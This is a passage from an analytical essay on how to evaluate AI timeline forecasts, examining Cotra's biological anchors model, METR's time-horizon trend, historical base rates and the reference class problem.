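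They also recommend looking for hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument assumes that a real computer program is like an ideal formal system with instant access to everything it can prove, but it may be more like a fallible person. Finding an assumption doesn't show it is false, but it gives the two sides something specific to argue about.

Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1* applies the scheme to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten men could make a significant advance in AI in one summer. Armstrong classifies the proposal as a plan that relied on expert judgement and the outside view, since the organisers had solved many problems that looked similar. A leading computer of the time had 73,728 bits of memory, so a plan to build AI on such machines included the hidden assumption that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

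### Sorting the claims in Biological Anchors

Sixty-five years later, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the comparison between computers and brains explicit. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when someone could afford it. The dates are now outdated, but Cotra explained her assumptions so openly that her model is a good one to try the procedure on.

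The event she forecast was the development of a model that could do almost all the tasks of people who work remotely, especially scientific research. Her forecast was conditional because she did not try to model outside events that might halt normal progress. A reader later objected that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, forecasts with this condition would have left out one of the most important factors.

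The date depends on five claims:

- how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020
- how fast better methods would reduce that amount
- how fast computing would become cheaper
- how much someone would spend on a single training run
- that transformative AI would arrive at about the time when the training became affordable

For the amount of computation, most of her estimates used this formula:

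training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs to do one second's worth of human thinking. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of such thinking the model does before it gets useful feedback. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. K × P^α is the number of times the model has to think for H seconds and get feedback. Cotra estimated this number partly from experiments with smaller models.

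Raising H from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 32 million. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible. Her median estimates of the total ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

Cotra's data were measurements of past hardware prices, spending on training and improvements in methods. Even these needed interpretation. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra concluded that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had used an older chip as her reference, overlooked the discounts that large companies get and underestimated how efficiently they used their chips. At the rate of improvement she had assumed, hardware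 would take about eight years to improve by that factor.

**Analogy.** Her central estimate was that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. One of her six hypotheses was based on evolution instead of a single brain. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and she estimated that all their brains together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, mostly in creatures as simple as tiny worms. Multiplying the two gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

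Inferring ability from computation requires a theory of why enough training would produce the abilities in question. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra's approach as treating computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which makes it a measurable proxy for the harder question of when transformative AI will arrive. AI systems had become much more capable as researchers trained larger models, but nobody had trained a model of the size Cotra was discussing.

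**Model structure.** Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, then calculated how much data it would need. In 2022 researchers found that models make the best use of a given amount of computation when trained on more data than her formula assumed. This finding allowed better results from the same computation, yet it pushed the date in her forecast later. That seems to be a consequence of fixing the model's size in advance rather than a fact about AI.

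**Judgement.** Cotra gave a 90% chance that the evolutionary amount of computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. She gave an 80% chance that the largest of her neural network estimates, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might give that only about a third. She said dividing the probability among the hypotheses depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

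Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050.

### Which claims moved the date

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. The most important reason was that she changed the event she was forecasting. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate the rest of science. She also said that she had not put much thought into her forecasts of spending and technical progress, and that she should have accounted for growing investment speeding them up. Someone who saw only the two medians could easily attribute the whole change to faster progress in AI.

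In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar put superforecasters' forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model. This moved the median date much further in the other direction, to about 2090.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
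| Time for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Spending made the biggest difference. If it doubled every 2.5 years for 25 years, it would grow about a thousandfold, but at the superforecasters' rate it would grow only about eightfold. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about improvements in methods, though their question covered only image recognition.

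The 2090 date came from the model, not from the superforecasters themselves. Hadshar used their inputs but kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need, because nobody had asked the superforecasters about that. With these inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability by 2070 was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year.

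### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AI much sooner, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computer programs may use computation so differently that an estimate of the brain's computation carries no information about when AI will arrive. In his view, AI's arrival depends on when people discover methods that work, which such estimates don't help predict.

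The wiki page *Bio Anchors* quotes an example of this problem from the dispute. In it, someone tries to play professional-level Go using only the methods of 2006, but with eight to sixteen times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. If better methods just halved the necessary computation every three years or so, that should be about enough. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train deep neural networks, and it is hard to believe that a few more computers would have made up for that gap in knowledge.

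Karnofsky (2021) had already defended the model against sceptics in general in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI in the way the model assumed, and accepted that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner or a lack of suitable training data could delay it. He used the model only to rule out extreme opinions. He could sympathise with probabilities between 25% and 75% for arrival by 2060, for example, because by then people would be able to afford enormous training runs and would have had forty years to solve the other problems.

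This defence works better against very late dates than against very early ones. If someone can eventually afford as much computation as evolution used, some method will plausibly succeed, however differently brains and computers work. But an argument that transformative AI will probably not arrive early has to show that much smaller amounts of computation will not be enough, and if Yudkowsky is right, the comparison with brains cannot show this.

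Karnofsky also thought that arrival by 2036 would require several uncertain things to go right. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a long delay would too, since every route to powerful AI would have to fail, including better training, breaking long tasks into short ones and entirely new methods. Karnofsky answered that people could also have listed several possible routes in 1970 or 1990. They were disagreeing about the third step of the procedure, and the claims behind a late date are worth listing as well as those behind an early one.

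### What has happened to the inputs

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared the inputs to Cotra's model with what had happened since. He found that she had been fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Her largest error was underestimating improvements in methods, which she expected to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The more recent estimate was 3 times.

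With the other, smaller errors included, effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, the actual rate produces about a 140,000-fold increase, and the expected rate about a 600-fold increase. If growth stayed constant, a trillionfold increase would take about 12 years at the actual rate instead of 22 at the expected one.

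Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Anyone applying the fifth step of the procedure in 2020 would have picked out this claim, because it had weak support and a large effect on the date.

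Alexander concludes that Cotra was right to expect steady, measurable progress, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not yet appeared. That is a fair reading of the model's inputs, but the inputs are only part of the model. Faster growth in computation doesn't show that Cotra was right about how much computation transformative AI will need, and it doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection to the comparison with the brain.

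### How a calculation comes to look like data

To forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, Cotra multiplied measured prices by estimates about brains, then averaged the results using weights she chose. The date therefore depends partly on her judgment, and it could be decades off if the weights are wrong, even if the arithmetic is exact. Cotra seems to have anticipated this problem, since she asked readers not to share the report by posting only its main graphics.

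Mislabelling usually happens when people repeat a forecast. One person cites the model for a date, the next cites "research" for it, and the conditions and weights disappear. The 2090 figure could easily be misreported as "superforecasters expect transformative AI in 2090". Alexander also mentions a recalculation by John Crox, using newer data, that gave 2030. Crox used a later model by Tom Davidson that also allows for AI speeding up its own development, so his result is not a corrected version of Cotra's, though a reader might take it for one.

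It is also a mistake to dismiss a whole model because some of it is judgement. A sceptic who rejects Cotra's weights still has to explain what they expect to happen as computing becomes cheaper, since the measurements don't depend on the weights. Asking what observation would correct a number helps to check its label. A new price list could correct a hardware price, but no observation available in 2020 could have settled how much weight to give the evolution hypothesis.

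### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, so companies knew what they had to achieve to keep up with competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

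This affects how strongly the trend supports a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They thought Moore's law would pass this test, though perhaps only in a market economy. If the law held partly because companies aimed for it, it also depended on those companies continuing to believe in it and having the money to pursue it.

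AI forecasts could work the same way. If investors read that transformative AI is near and pay for more data centres, spending will rise as the forecast predicted. The extra computing power may well make transformative AI arrive sooner. But the rise in spending is weak evidence that the forecaster was right about AI, because investors would also have spent more if they had believed a mistaken forecast.

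A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues hope their 2027 forecast will persuade companies to slow down, and if it does, 2027 may pass without a superhuman AI researcher. Their condition about deliberate slowdowns covers this case, but a forecaster could also use such a condition to excuse any missed date by claiming that the warning had worked. To prevent this, forecasters should say in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a public agreement to limit training runs or a measurable fall in spending on them.

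## Checking conclusions drawn from measured trends

The data in a forecast usually show growth in some quantity, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Getting a date for transformative AI from such data takes three steps: measuring the quantity, extending its past growth into the future, and claiming that some value of it would amount to transformative AI. The measurements support the first step but only partly support the second, which also needs a reason to expect the growth to continue. They can't support the third by themselves, because nobody has yet seen what happens when the quantity reaches that value.

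METR's time horizon is the obvious trend to examine. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI and has based some of its forecasts on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a measure that could compare very different AI systems, because most tests become too easy within a few years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-stage method.

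1. They timed people on a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks ranged from picking out the right kind of file in a list (3 seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster (8 hours). For most tasks, the length is the average time of the skilled professionals who succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.

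2. They gave the same tasks to AI systems, about eight times each, and counted every attempt as a success or a failure.

3. For each system, they fitted a curve relating success to task length:

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

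4. They plotted each system's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which gives a constant doubling time.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

A time horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. It doesn't mean that the system can do every task of that length. If a system has a time horizon of 10 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks, the same curve gives it a 20% chance on a 50-hour task.

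The choice of a 50% success rate makes a large difference to anyone who needs reliable work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter, and the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure time horizons at such high success rates with confidence. But the choice hardly affected the growth rate in their data, where the 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days.

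In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). On these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's progress report that month already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", meaning the best systems succeeded at almost all of the tasks.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent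 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Both articles are second-hand, so their figures deserve less confidence than METR's own.

### What a time horizon captures

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. For a time horizon, it depends on whether the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI, and on whether METR's tasks resemble the work that matters.

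Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the first of these using METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper also reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's calculation of time horizons doesn't use release dates, so it could not have built in that growth by accident.

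The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), thought the strikingly clear trend suggested that METR was measuring something real. This is a fair inference, because a meaningless measure would be unlikely to rise so regularly for six years, but it leaves open how general the thing being measured is. *General capability* (2026), an essay on measures of AI progress, points out that a system's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, so steady improvement in the score would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

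METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from most jobs, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its list of differences. A computer can score all the tasks, none of them involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Kwa and colleagues had tested for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while someone is working. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. Messiness therefore seems to lower the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the range of tasks METR tested.

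Time horizons vary even more with the type of task. A January 2026 note by METR reports similar time horizons for mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

Even within software, how long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI systems performed as METR would have predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor a month would take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours.

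### Extending the trend to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching that from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon requires a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and estimates from METR's data vary. The original study gave 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

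The starting point is also uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement extremely noisy. The table shows when each combination reaches 167 hours, counting from February 2026.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
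| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 207 days | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

With the central estimate of 12 hours, the choice of doubling time changes the date by 15 months. The 66-hour column already looks wrong, because if GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, it is well short of a month.

The rows also come from different versions of the data. METR warns against comparing the two versions' growth rates over the whole period because it did not retest models from before 2023. When it combined the old results for those models with the new results for later ones, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as in the old data. The shorter doubling times therefore come mostly from looking at recent years alone.

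Forecasters can check an extrapolated trend against new models as they appear. Extending o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 with the 207-day doubling time would have predicted about 5 hours by February 2026, but METR's central estimate was more than twice that. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that the time horizon would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which now looks late. Starting from a time horizon of one 40-hour week when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months, gives a one-month horizon in April 2027. That agrees fairly well with the middle row of the table, though METR changed the tasks in between.

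### How well extended trends have done before

Other technologies have a longer record. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), collected historical costs for 53 technologies and tested a simple forecasting rule on them using hindcasts, which are forecasts made after the event using only the data available at an earlier date. For each technology, they took a few years of costs, assumed costs would keep falling at the same average rate, and compared the forecast with what happened.

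The rule worked well enough to be useful, and its errors followed a pattern. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. (The errors are in the logarithm of the cost, so they correspond to percentages.) The first term comes from random good and bad years, which add up over time. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, and it dominates when the forecast extends much further than the data. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one.

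By this standard, two or three years of time-horizon data can reasonably be used to forecast the following year, but not 2040. A long record would reduce the second term only if the growth rate had stayed the same. This is a dilemma for anyone using METR's data, because the most relevant models are recent and cover a short period.

The hindcasts may also make extrapolation look safer than it is for AI. Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs had shown no clear improvement, so their sample over-represents trends that lasted. They also forecast costs, which anyone can look up, while a time horizon comes from a test that METR designed and has to keep replacing. Their results apply more directly to the price of computing than to the length of tasks that AI can do.

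### Effort and new ideas

A trend is more trustworthy if people understand what has been driving it. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that people can confidently expect from more work and resources. They call Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example, since the efforts of many engineers in different fields average out to steady growth. Insight is progress that needs new and unexpected ideas. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, for example, but nobody can predict from that work when one of them will prove it.

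Progress in AI has depended partly on new ideas. Around the end of 2024, companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to produce models that reason at length before answering. The time horizon kept growing after this change in approach, possibly faster than before. Someone who expects the trend to continue can argue that, with thousands of researchers at work, new ideas arrive at a fairly steady rate.

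That argument is strongest for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly concerned programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted. Automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier to apply in those fields, so companies can make further progress largely by repeating what has worked. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because people may not find out for months whether it was good. Progress on such tasks could depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and nobody can predict from a trend in programming when someone will have it.

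Effort can also reach a limit. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can raise that share many times over, and its models may improve unusually fast while it does so. Once the share is near 100%, the company needs more computing power or better methods to keep up that pace. A doubling time of 89 days could reflect such a temporary rise. A forecaster needs to say which inputs would have to grow, and who would pay for them, to justify extending the trend for several years.

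### Signs that a trend is unreliable

Saturation is the most common problem. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once AI systems succeed at most of the longest tasks, a handful of results can determine the time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* looked at tasks lasting one to four hours, of which METR's original set had only 14. It is unclear exactly which tasks these were, but most of the published tasks of about that length were cybersecurity competitions or machine-learning engineering. A company could train its models on similar problems and raise their time horizon considerably without making them much better at anything else.

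A conclusion is also less trustworthy if it depends on how someone scores or analyses the results. In March 2026 METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. If time horizons double every 89 days, a 20% cut delays an extrapolated date by only about a month, but METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to scoring and analysis choices as models saturated its tasks. METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts.

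A third sign is a growth rate that changes with the starting date, as METR's does. Anyone who picks the starting date after seeing the data can make the trend look faster or slower. A forecaster who starts in 2024 should give a reason that doesn't come from the curve, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and should also show the result for other years. The choice of models can also change the apparent trend. Zvi concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, such as those in METR's study of Anthropic.

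Different measures may also disagree. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to another set of machine-learning problems, using a language model to estimate how long people would take. The doubling time was 4.8 months, close to METR's recent figures, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours instead of METR's 12. OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text before any further training shows a very different trend. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement. Neither measure is wrong, since OpenAI measured its models before reinforcement learning. But a forecaster who had extended OpenAI's trend in 2025 would have expected almost no progress.

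### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the most direct attempt to compare these trends with real work. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that their own staff give them. Naam calculates from this data that AI systems can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

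He compared these figures with estimates from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models that took different tests. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the index has no outside unit such as human working time. This allows it to cover more kinds of test, but a point on it has no everyday meaning. Naam relates points to working time with a rule of thumb. Among the models that METR had tested, a five-point rise went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI has put recent growth at about 15 points a year, which would mean a doubling about every four months.

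Using this rule, Naam found that benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could actually do at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too long. As evidence that the gap is widening, he notes that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

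Part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the code, whereas OpenAI's and Google's staff work on their own projects. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of about ten. If METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code applied here, the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about two- to sevenfold.

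His conclusion about growth also depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's pair of figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a rough comparison:

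| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. Measured at 50% success, their progress on real work was not far behind METR's trend, while at 80% it was as slow as Naam says. These estimates are rough, because each curve has two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

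The index's steady rise makes it unlikely that progress is confined to METR's particular tasks, but the index doesn't independently confirm the time horizon. *General capability* points out that both show an acceleration in 2024, which could come from the same flaw, because people design benchmarks around what current models can almost do. The essay also compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index therefore can't prove that AI is improving at a constant rate.

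Naam's comparison shows that nobody should read a benchmark time horizon as the length of work that a company can safely hand over to AI. OpenAI's results also vary too much by task for one number to describe them. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The comparison doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks METR tests, or that progress on real work will stay slow. The Google data cover a single period, and the benchmark side relies on Naam's rule of thumb because METR's old tasks were too easy to measure the newest models.

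### From a month-long task to transformative AI

If METR measured a time horizon of 167 hours in the spring of 2027, an AI system would be able to complete half of a set of month-long software tasks. That result alone would not show that transformative AI had arrived or was about to. The ability would also have to extend from software to the rest of science or to most paid work, and from tasks with clear answers to tasks that need judgement. The system would have to be reliable and cheap enough to use.

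AI systems have automated much less work than their test results might suggest, even for short tasks. When the best systems had time horizons of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why they hadn't automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own.

METR's November update included some tests of judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence about whether AI can take over that research. But it covers only one kind of task at one point in time, so it is weak evidence about how quickly models are improving at that task.

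A time horizon of a month would still be informative. Sarma and colleagues suggest that when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, people who expect AGI to take much longer should revise their assumptions. This is sensible, because some sceptics would not have expected that result so soon. But many people who expect transformative AI in 2035 or 2045 also expect AI to do month-long programming tasks within a few years, so the result would be only weak evidence for a 2028 forecast over theirs.

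Measuring AI research more directly would shorten the third step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one attempt, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced gains of about 1% and 1.5%. If expenditure horizons rose to millions of dollars across many research problems, that would be much better evidence of automated AI research than another doubling of the time horizon.

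## Checking historical analogies and base rates

Researchers have measured AI progress closely for only a few years, so forecasters also look at what happened with other technologies. Some compare AI with a single earlier case, such as electricity. Others use a base rate, which is how often something happened in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. Readers can check the historical facts, but they have to judge whether AI will resemble those cases, and that judgement is usually the weaker part of the argument.

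### What makes an analogy evidence

To argue by analogy is to infer that two cases that are alike in some known ways are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

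Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because irrelevant ones are easy to find. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. The warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate than Mars today, even though today's freezing Mars is more like the lakes, because cold makes life harder.

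The philosopher Mary Hesse thought an analogy could support an inference only if the known similarities between two cases were causally connected to the inferred feature, and the cases did not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. On Hesse's view, they could no longer do so after they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

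Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, considers these rules slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in the laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and electricity shared but knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Bartha proposes two conditions that allow for such cases:

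- In the familiar case, there is a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature.
- The same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference rules it out.

Reid's argument is weak on the first condition because he had no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life. Someone who argues that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electricity did has to explain what delayed electricity's effect and show that AI faces something similar.

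Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. Bartha distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and assigning it a probability. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then tested the idea against many other facts. Similarly, comparisons between AI and the industrial revolution are often a good reason to take the possibility of a large change seriously but a poor basis for predicting when it will happen.

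### The reference class problem

Base rates can correct overconfidence. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls working with a team that expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. One member then remembered that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the curriculum.

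The difficulty with base rates is choosing the reference class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. One spectator, Alfred, is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a former Scout and 33% as a Canadian. The most specific class, Canadian former Scouts, contains only Alfred, so it has no base rate.

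Transformative AI also belongs to many reference classes. It is a goal that a scientific field has pursued for seventy years, a technology that might transform the economy, and something that people have wrongly predicted before. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* shows how widely starting probabilities can vary, using the claim that this is the most important century in history. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky prefers to start from a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of those centuries a 1 in 1,000 chance.

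Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every informative account of probability has a version of the reference class problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a personal degree of confidence can avoid it by accepting any consistent set of numbers, but such an account gives no guidance about what to believe. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. Alfred's chance can then be 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian without contradiction. He concedes that people still have to decide which condition to rely on when they act.

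Roth and Tolbert found a way to partly resolve disagreements between models that make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit all the evidence so far but often disagree about which patients will be readmitted. Analysts can collect the patients to whom the first model gives a much higher risk than the second does, and count how many return. At least one model will be wrong about that group, and the analysts can correct it. The method needs many cases, so it does not help forecast the date of transformative AI, which is a single event.

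### A base rate for success after years of failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the probability of AGI, defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had received only annual updates on how much effort people had put in and whether they had succeeded. His method gave a 20% probability of AGI by 2100, which Karnofsky used as a guide to the burden of proof.

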